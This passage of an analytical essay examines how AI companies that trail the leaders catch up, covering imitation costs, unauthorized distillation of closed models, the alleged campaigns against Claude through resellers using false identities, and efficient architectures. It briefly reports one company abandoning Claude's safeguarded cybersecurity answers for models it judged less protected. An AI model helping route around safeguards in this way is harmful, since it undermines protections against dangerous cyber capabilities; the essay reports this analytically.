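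Anthropic may have copied o1 much faster than DeepSeek did. According to word of mouth cited in the Epoch AI essay, Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This would be a striking example of the four-minute-mile effect, unless Anthropic had already been working on something similar. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags would be longer than two weeks for Anthropic and four months for DeepSeek.

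### Imitation in other industries

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) measured the cost of imitating 48 new products, using data from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The follower in the example above spends slightly less than this average, at 53% of the leader's cost.

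The costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the original had cost. For one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper, often because the innovator had know-how from making related products that it did not reveal in its patents. The figures also include the cost of building factories and starting to market the product, which an imitator can't avoid by observing the innovator. The rough equivalents in AI are the costs of chips and the final training run.

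Patents did little to stop imitation. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the typical patent raised the cost of copying by an estimated 11%. Two of the unpatented products would have been cheaper to copy with a patent, because patenting them would have required the innovator to disclose information it was keeping secret. This may help explain why AI leaders worried about followers rely so much on secrecy.

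### Why a follower needs research of its own

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explain why know-how matters so much. They define absorptive capacity, the term Bostrom used, as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and they argue that it depends mostly on what a company already knows. They compare it to the way people learn. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. A company's knowledge builds up in the same way, so a company that neglects a field early on may be unable to catch up later, even if the information it needs is public.

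A company therefore does research both to invent things and to understand what others have invented. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) showed that knowledge spillovers from rivals can lead a company to spend more on research if it can use their work only by doing research itself. Economists usually expect spillovers to discourage research, because a company can wait for its rivals to do the work. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel) applies Cohen and Levinthal's idea to whole countries, to study why some catch up with the richest and others fall further behind.

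The AI cases fit this account fairly well. OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-3 than about o1, yet Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3 and DeepSeek took four months to match o1. DeepSeek already had a strong base model and a suitable training technique when o1 appeared. DeepMind was similarly well prepared when GPT-3 appeared.

Absorptive capacity also makes the evidence from research budgets harder to interpret. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) still devote far more of their research compute spending to experiments than to final runs, and Epoch AI correctly concludes that spillovers are not enough to eliminate the cost of experiments. Spillovers could still be strong, because the two companies may need some of those experiments to use the leaders' ideas at all. Denain and Wu add that the shares measure money, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a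 final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Some followers seem to skip experiments when they can. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* draws on a week of conversations with people in the industry in Beijing in early 2026. One person described a belief inside their organisation that months of experiments could turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next open-weight model. Others said that a leading US company might pay about $10 million for a set of expertly labelled data that the seller could not offer to anyone else for a month or two, and that Chinese companies could then buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. These followers still pay for data, but they benefit from the leader having taken the risk of buying first.

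These stories are unverified and off the record, and AI Proem gives reasons not to read too much into them. The Chinese companies that supposedly wait for DeepSeek also do a lot of their own training. Moonshot, for instance, built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier base model on roughly 15 trillion additional tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

### Training time and the leader's next model

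A follower that learned everything about a leader's new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run typically takes three months. If the leader is improving by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it gains almost 4 points in that time.

The delay is shorter if the follower can add the new capability to a model it already has. DeepSeek spent 55 days pre-training V3, but Epoch AI's figures imply that the first round of reasoning training for R1 could have taken little more than a week. A follower can therefore copy a new post-training method much faster than an advance that depends on a bigger or better pre-training run.

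While followers rebuild a capability, the leader is working on its next model. OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly meaning compute for reasoning training. The release of o3 showed followers that more of this training was worthwhile, but it did not reduce the compute they needed, and they had few dead ends left to avoid.

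In the worked example, narrowing ten approaches to two divides the compute needed for the capability by 1.9, and knowing the right approach from the start would divide it by 2.8. Neither saving comes close to making up for a tenfold difference in compute. The final run alone takes 3 units, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's 8.5 units has 0.85. Such a follower has to wait until chips or methods improve, as Meta did with GPT-3.

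A follower with the same budget as the leader is in a much better position, because it has 4 units left after matching the leader and can use them to try to build something the leader doesn't have. Observing the leader doesn't help with that, because nobody has shown which approach works, or whether any does. If that search also involves ten approaches, it will take 5.5 units on average before the final run, which is more than the 4 units the follower saved by copying.

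The follower's discoveries can also help the leader. Amodei regarded DeepSeek's V3 as a more important innovation than R1. He singled out the company's handling of the key-value cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier text, and its unusually extensive use of mixture of experts. He expected US companies to adopt any of these ideas they had not already found and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars.

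Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, and then finds a way to double its efficiency. The leader's advantage in effective compute falls from tenfold to fivefold, but returns to tenfold once the leader adopts the same idea. The leader has the staff and chips to test the idea quickly, and if the follower has published its weights and a technical report, the leader hardly needs to search for it.

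## Training on the leader's outputs

A follower that trains on the leader's answers doesn't have to discover how the leader's model learned to produce them. This is called distillation, where the stronger model is the *teacher* and the model that learns from it is the *student*. Leaders distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Disputes arise when a follower distills a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

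### From prompts to a trained student

The follower begins by choosing prompts, which largely determine what its model can learn. If it asks the leader's model only programming questions, it won't get examples of legal reasoning. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026, variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A follower can also reuse requests from its own customers, which show what people want from a model.

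The follower then collects the teacher's answers and throws out the bad ones, because a student model learns mistakes as readily as good work. A program can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but a person or another model has to judge an essay or a business plan.

Finally, the follower trains the student on the remaining answers. The training method depends on how much of the teacher's output the follower can see. A language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities. A follower that has the teacher's whole list can train the student to match it, using this loss:

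loss = (1/n) × Σ_j Σ_v q_j(v) × log[q_j(v) / p_j(v)]

Here q_j(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position j, p_j(v) is the student's probability for the same token, and n is the number of tokens in the text. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

A follower that has only the teacher's text uses a simpler loss:

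loss = −(1/n) × Σ_j log p_j(a_j)

a_j is the token the teacher wrote at position j. The loss is small if the student would probably have written the same text. Developers use the same formula in pre-training, with text from the internet in place of the teacher's answers.

Suppose only three tokens are possible at some position. The teacher gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. If the follower has the teacher's full list of probabilities, a single training step raises the student's probability for the first token and lowers the other two in the right proportions. Text shows the follower only one token. If it is the first, the student learns to give it a higher probability but doesn't learn that the second was a reasonable alternative.

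More answers make up for this, because the second token will appear in about 30% of them. Averaged over the teacher's answers, the text loss equals the matching loss plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. With unlimited answers, both losses would therefore favor the same student. Text is a noisier training signal, so the follower has to collect more of it.

Outsiders can usually train only on a closed model's text, since most providers have stopped returning token probabilities. Epoch AI notes that "distillation" originally meant matching the probabilities, though people now use the word for training on text as well. Outsiders can't use some variants at all. For example, Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained.

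The follower also cannot use *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every step. This gives the student practice in recovering from its own errors, which it gets little of when trained only on the teacher's answers. With a closed model, the nearest substitute is to have the teacher grade answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did this by having Claude score answers against a set of criteria, to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. One grade for a whole answer contains far less information than a list of probabilities for each token.

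### What the student keeps

Early attempts to imitate closed models were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style and closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that were rare in the training data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would do better to improve their base models.

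Two years later, DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with much better results. It trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI lists the scores:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
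| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The largest student model kept 91% of R1's score on AIME, while the smallest kept 36%. On MATH, even the smallest kept 86%, so a follower that reported only MATH scores would make distillation look far more powerful than it is. The smallest model's GPQA Diamond score isn't much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

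The training set had about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, that much text would cost $60,000. Even at ten times the price, it would cost less than the roughly $1 million DeepSeek spent on R1's first round of reasoning training.

Epoch AI says these student models were trained to match R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples. If DeepSeek is right, a follower could do the same with any closed model that showed its full reasoning, which leaders now try to prevent.

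DeepSeek used more than 25 times as many tokens as the largest set in the 2023 experiments, and its examples included long passages of reasoning that a student could learn to reproduce step by step. The Qwen base models were also much stronger than those of 2023, so the R1 students' results don't contradict the advice to improve the base model.

The compute saved by distillation is harder to measure. Epoch AI finds that the R1 students reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to a model's general ability.

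Epoch AI's broader evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's mini models respond so quickly that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

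From this, Epoch AI weakly concludes that a follower could get close to a leader's general abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If a follower had a tenth of the leader's compute, a fourfold saving would reduce the effective gap from 10 times to 2.5 times. But the saving applies only to abilities that the teacher model already has.

### The alleged campaigns

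Anthropic has made the most detailed allegations about unauthorized distillation. It named three companies in February 2026. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators that Reuters saw and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) added newer and much larger counts. Each figure below is the minimum number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to a company.

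| Company | February | June letter | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | | | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic says the companies mostly reached Claude through resellers that used false identities.

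Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, payment patterns and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies saw the same actors on their own systems in some cases. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the underlying records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a US think tank on technology and national security, treats the earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

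The number of exchanges also overstates the amount of new training material. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected.

Other requests helped followers in ways beyond distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba trained three generations of Qwen on Claude's written-out reasoning, and also used Claude to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning and to research new architectures. A follower that uses the leader's model for this kind of work could develop methods that the leader doesn't have, which it could never do by copying answers alone.

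In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and believe the Chinese government probably knew. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, and that DeepSeek used American models to train V3 and R1.

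The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released the original R1, which surprised the industry, in January 2025, so those two models could only have contributed to later versions with the same names. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and are old enough to have contributed to the original, but the agencies don't estimate how much they added.

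### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter. After the agencies published their advisory, China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific self-reliance (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

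Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a more specific answer that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave in July. Xian pointed out that K3 launched on 15 July, two weeks after Fable went public on 1 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS".

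Fifteen days is too short to pre-train a large model, so Fable can't have been the source of most of K3's training. But a company can fine-tune a nearly finished model much faster than that. Fable was also in use before July. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the restrictions on it to 12 June, so some customers already had access by then. Xian's reply therefore weakens the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers to improve K3 in the last weeks before launch.

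Several outside experts also defended Moonshot, calling the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noting that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft, and it would be just as strong if all of K3's capabilities came from Fable.

### How much distillation explains

NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That scale and sophistication show that the companies thought the data was worth a lot of effort, but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

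A rough token count gives some idea of what the data could have done. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. On that assumption, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would contain 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distill R1. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens.

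Even Alibaba's total is only a tenth of the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to further train the base model for Kimi K2.5. Because these amounts are large for post-training but small for pre-training, distillation could account for much of a follower's skill at reasoning or programming, but the follower still had to build the base model with its own chips and engineers.

Lambert takes roughly this position. He wrote that the data MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But he argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower would have to build the practice tasks and run that training itself. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls distillation "not a panacea" and predicts that changes to it, such as new regulation, won't decide the balance between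 open and closed models.

Other analysts give more credit to engineering. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese companies, short of compute, had found ways to make attention about ten times more efficient. Such gains help explain how followers can offer good models at low prices. They are weaker evidence about where the models' abilities came from, since a company that uses efficient attention can also distill its competitors' models.

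The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Distillation could be a small share of the work and still determine whether a model is competitive or mediocre. To test this, a company would have to train the same base model with and without the leader's answers. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Benchmark scores can't settle the question, as SCSP acknowledges, because they don't show whether progress came from distillation or from Chinese engineering.

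Some people have looked for traces of distillation in the models themselves, for example by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results of that comparison could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

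Kimi K3's uneven abilities may be another sign of distillation. K3 does well on general benchmarks, but in a joint British and American government evaluation it scored only 32.2% on writing software exploits, against 76.2% for the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would give a follower many examples of ordinary programming but very few of exploits. The evaluators tested the US models with these safeguards switched off, so the results reflect abilities that followers have little chance to copy.

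Zhipu's behavior fits this explanation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model whose protections it considered weaker. So at least one follower found that a leader could stop it from copying a particular skill.

But Anthropic also found that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about the subject, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a lack of exploit examples should have hurt K3 less than The Decoder supposes. Chinese models have also trailed US models on cyber tasks since at least early 2025, before Fable 5 existed. Moonshot may have done less reinforcement learning on exploits, which would produce the same pattern whether or not it distilled Claude.

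### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model can surpass its teacher, rather than only match it as a perfect copy would, if it copies the teacher's successes and avoids some of its failures. One way is to learn from several teachers. Suppose one leader's model solves 90% of programming problems and 60% of mathematics problems, while another's solves 60% and 90%, so each averages 75%. A student that perfectly learned programming from the first and mathematics from the second would average 90%.

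This student would be the best model overall, though at each task it would be no better than the best teacher for that task. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each US model, and their list for MiniMax's M2 includes both Claude and Gemini models. In practice, the leaders' strengths overlap more than in this example, so the gain would be smaller.

Filtering out a teacher's wrong answers can also produce training data that is better than the teacher's average answer. If a teacher solves a type of problem only 10% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 57% of the time. A follower that trains a student on only the correct answers could teach it to solve problems the teacher usually gets wrong.

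The measured benefit is much smaller than this arithmetic suggests. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The teacher made eight attempts at every question, and the students trained only on the correct ones. This raised their average accuracy by about one percentage point at best. They still scored lower than models of the same size that had done reinforcement learning themselves, even when the teacher was one of those models.

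Results are better when the student also learns from its own successes. Zhong and colleagues used on-policy distillation to teach small models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. One student began with a success rate of 16.5%, while its much larger teacher managed 68.9%. During training, the student passed the teacher and reached 82.8%, then fell back to 73.7%. The same rise and fall occurred in 9 of 11 runs.

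Zhong and colleagues explain this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each one right 83% of the time, so it completes the task 69% of the time. The student gets the first decision right 99% of the time but the second only 10%, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. Training moves both of the student's rates towards 83%. If the second rate rises faster than the first falls, the student's overall success rate climbs to 82% before falling to the teacher's 69%. The speeds are illustrative, but the real students behaved similarly. At their peak, they solved 57% of the tasks their teachers usually failed.

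The decline comes from the matching loss, which pushes the student towards the teacher's choice even where the student's own choice worked. So Zhong and colleagues switched off the teacher's correction wherever a successful student had been more confident in its choice than the teacher was, and added a term that kept those choices likely. Students trained this way finished up to 20 points above their teachers and kept their gains.

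Other experiments found similar effects in mathematics. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters remained well short of a teacher with 4 billion when trained by plain imitation. The student overtook the teacher once its own right and wrong answers determined which of the teacher's signals it followed most closely. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% on six tests, against 73.8% for a teacher with 30 billion. However, that teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the student did more arithmetic per token than the teacher.

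These students surpassed small open-weight teachers on tasks where a program could recognise success. They also had the teacher's probabilities for their own attempts, which a leader's closed model won't provide. A follower can still train a model to imitate the leader's text and then continue with reinforcement learning, as long as it has the compute and the practice tasks. Imitation gives the model a better starting point, and further progress depends on rewards for correct results, which can take the model past anything the teacher wrote.

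Combining imitation with reinforcement learning doesn't always work better than using one alone, though. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared several ways of combining them. Distillation alone improved quickly and then stalled, while reinforcement learning alone improved slowly. Training on the sum of the two losses was slightly worse than either. The best method used the teacher's preferences to assign more of the reward to some parts of the student's attempts than to others. It raised one student's score from 44.5 to 56.0, about 3 points more than distillation or reinforcement learning alone.

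A follower that surpasses the model it copied may still trail the leader, because the leader can run the same kind of training on its own model, with full access to its probabilities and hidden reasoning and usually with more compute. Suppose a follower matches the leader's public model and then gains 5 points through reinforcement learning. If the leader gains 8 points over the same months, the follower has passed the model it copied but fallen 3 points further behind the leader.

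## Whether a better architecture can make up for less compute

A follower that only learns from the leader can end up with the leader's methods at best. To surpass a leader that has more compute, it needs better methods of its own, and people who think this could happen usually have a new architecture in mind. Their argument has three premises:

1. The follower finds a better design than the leader's.
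2. The design is efficient enough to offset the leader's extra compute.
3. The leader does not adopt the design in time.

### The break-even condition

Since effective compute is E = C × e, a follower (F) passes the leader (L) only if

e_F / e_L > C_L / C_F

A follower has more effective compute than the leader only if its advantage in efficiency is greater than the leader's advantage in compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore needs methods more than ten times as efficient as the leader's. A method four times as efficient would raise its effective compute from 0.1 to 0.4 of the leader's, but this would fall back to 0.1 once the leader copied the method.

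The C in this condition is the compute used to train each model, and the gap in C can be smaller than the gap between the companies' total budgets. If a leader spent 9.6% of its research compute budget on its final run, as OpenAI did in 2024, and a follower with a tenth of that budget spent 22.6%, as MiniMax may have done, the leader's final run would be only about 4.2 times as large as the follower's. A fourfold advantage in efficiency would almost make up for that difference. But a follower that puts more of its compute into one run has less left for the experiments that might find a more efficient method.

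### What efficient designs do

*Mixture of experts* reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of weights with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small "router" that scores the experts for each token. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

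output = Σ g_i × expert_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, and g_i is the weight the router gives to expert i.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10^24 operations. A dense network of the same size would have needed 18 times as many. Kimi K3 uses an even smaller fraction of its network. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the model runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or an estimated 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

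The true saving is much less than eighteenfold, because a mixture-of-experts network is less capable than a dense network with the same total number of parameters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that the saving is about twofold. The developer also needs enough chips to hold all the experts in memory, including those a given token doesn't use.

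DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* (MLA) saves memory. Attention compares each new token with every earlier one. For each earlier token, the model stores a "key", which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a "value", which holds the information the token contributes. V3 has 128 attention "heads" working in parallel, each using keys and values of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

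MLA compresses all of this into 512 numbers and adds 64 for the token's position, so the model stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, 57 times fewer than with ordinary attention. During training, the model learns how to compress the keys and values and how to recover what each head needs. DeepSeek reported that V2, its first model with MLA, needed 93% less memory for keys and values than its previous model, which already shared them between heads.

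Moonshot's *Kimi Delta Attention*, used in K3, replaces the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. This memory is a table of numbers, M, that returns a value when the model looks up a key. When the model reads a new token with key k and value v, it first fades parts of the old memory. It then looks up k and corrects part of the error:

new M = faded M + β × k × (v − value returned for k)

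The number β sets the size of the correction, and the model learns how quickly to fade each part of the memory. Processing each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the input is, whereas ordinary attention compares the millionth token with the 999,999 before it.

A fixed memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so K3 uses this technique in only three of every four attention layers. In Kimi Linear, an experimental model Moonshot released in 2025, the technique cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster with inputs of 1 million tokens.

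K3 also changes how information passes between layers. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so each layer's share of the total shrinks as the network gets deeper. With Moonshot's "Attention Residuals", a layer can give more weight to the earlier layers most useful to it. To reduce computation, K3 groups layers into blocks and weights the blocks instead of individual layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute.

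### Whether a follower can find a better design

MLA and Kimi Delta Attention show that followers can invent important components. A shortage of compute may encourage this. Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a leader loses many times more when an experiment fails at full scale. Brendan Burke, the Futurum analyst who told Osmonbekov about the Chinese companies' more efficient attention, similarly said that US companies had at first applied more compute to an inefficient technique.

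But a shortage of compute also makes ideas harder to test. Tadepalli points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a design whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small run, and could even make a small model worse. A follower might test such a design and wrongly discard it, while a leader with more compute could try it at a larger scale.

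In the past, new methods have tended to come from companies with a lot of compute. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI developed modern transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and the "scaling laws" that predict how models improve with compute. It thinks such companies are more likely than rivals with less compute to find new methods quickly.

A follower also can't easily tell whether its design is better than the leader's. Moonshot could compare K3 with its own earlier models, but not with an unpublished architecture at Anthropic or OpenAI. A leader may have found the same idea a year earlier and kept it secret, in which case the invention only helps the follower catch up.

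### Whether a design can save enough compute

MLA and Kimi Delta Attention mostly save memory and time on long inputs, which matters most when people use the model. They don't reduce training compute by the same factor. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer cut training compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while multi-query attention, an older way to reduce the same memory, didn't reduce it.

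An architecture that needs less compute to generate output still helps a follower indirectly, because the follower can serve its customers with fewer chips and use the rest for research. Faster output also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate many attempts.

Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency for K3, which includes gains from better data and recipes. If the leader's methods had started out no better than Moonshot's and had not improved, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have needed a tenfold gain to catch up. A 2.5-fold gain would have raised its effective compute from 0.1 to 0.25 of the leader's.

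The leader's methods don't stand still, though. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods improve by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute, F:

capability = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and data for every size, so the differences in capability came from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

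This estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give quite different values of k, and the plausible yearly gain ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

If efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, a follower's methods would have to be about 15 months ahead of the leader's to be ten times as efficient. K3's gain of 2.5 times equals about six months of progress at that rate. At the slower rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a tenfold advantage would require a lead of 27 months.

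Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It found that from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match a capability level that another model had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This rate is relevant to catching up, but it doesn't measure how quickly anyone develops methods better than the leader's.

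A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that most of the result came from a few inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers, Meta and xAI, were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. Later models could match them with less compute because these models were so inefficient.

With DeepSeek-V3, a follower used better architecture, data and engineering to make up for an elevenfold difference in chip time, though the company it beat, Meta, was not the leader. Epoch AI notes that V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. Meta had used about 31 million hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released five months earlier. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks.

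### What it means if methods matter more than compute

Anthropic has recently given more weight to methods. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally estimated.

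The figures from Ho and colleagues support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 of that. Anthropic's statement also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" models in the statement could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable.

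This means followers need fewer chips than they might have thought to train a model as good as Claude, but they also need Anthropic's methods, which are mostly secret. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If so, followers start behind in both C and e. A follower with a tenth of the compute and methods half as efficient would need a twentyfold improvement to catch up.

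Compute also helps the leader find better methods. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So a leader that got ahead through better methods can still be hard to beat without a similar amount of compute.

### Why a shared design can help the leader more

Before the transformer, the best language models used a network called an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks of both kinds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

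They then extrapolated to larger training runs. Together, all the methods from 2012 to 2023 that they considered reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 20 in runs of 10^16 operations, but by a factor of about 3,360 in runs of 10^22, a typical size for notable models in 2023. On average, each tenfold increase in compute made this factor about 2.3 times larger.

A new design can widen the gap even if everyone adopts it at the same time. If a leader has ten times the follower's compute and both switch from LSTMs to the newer methods, the leader gains about 2.3 times as much from the switch. An LSTM would then need about 23 times as much compute to match the leader's model as to match the follower's, up from ten times before the switch.

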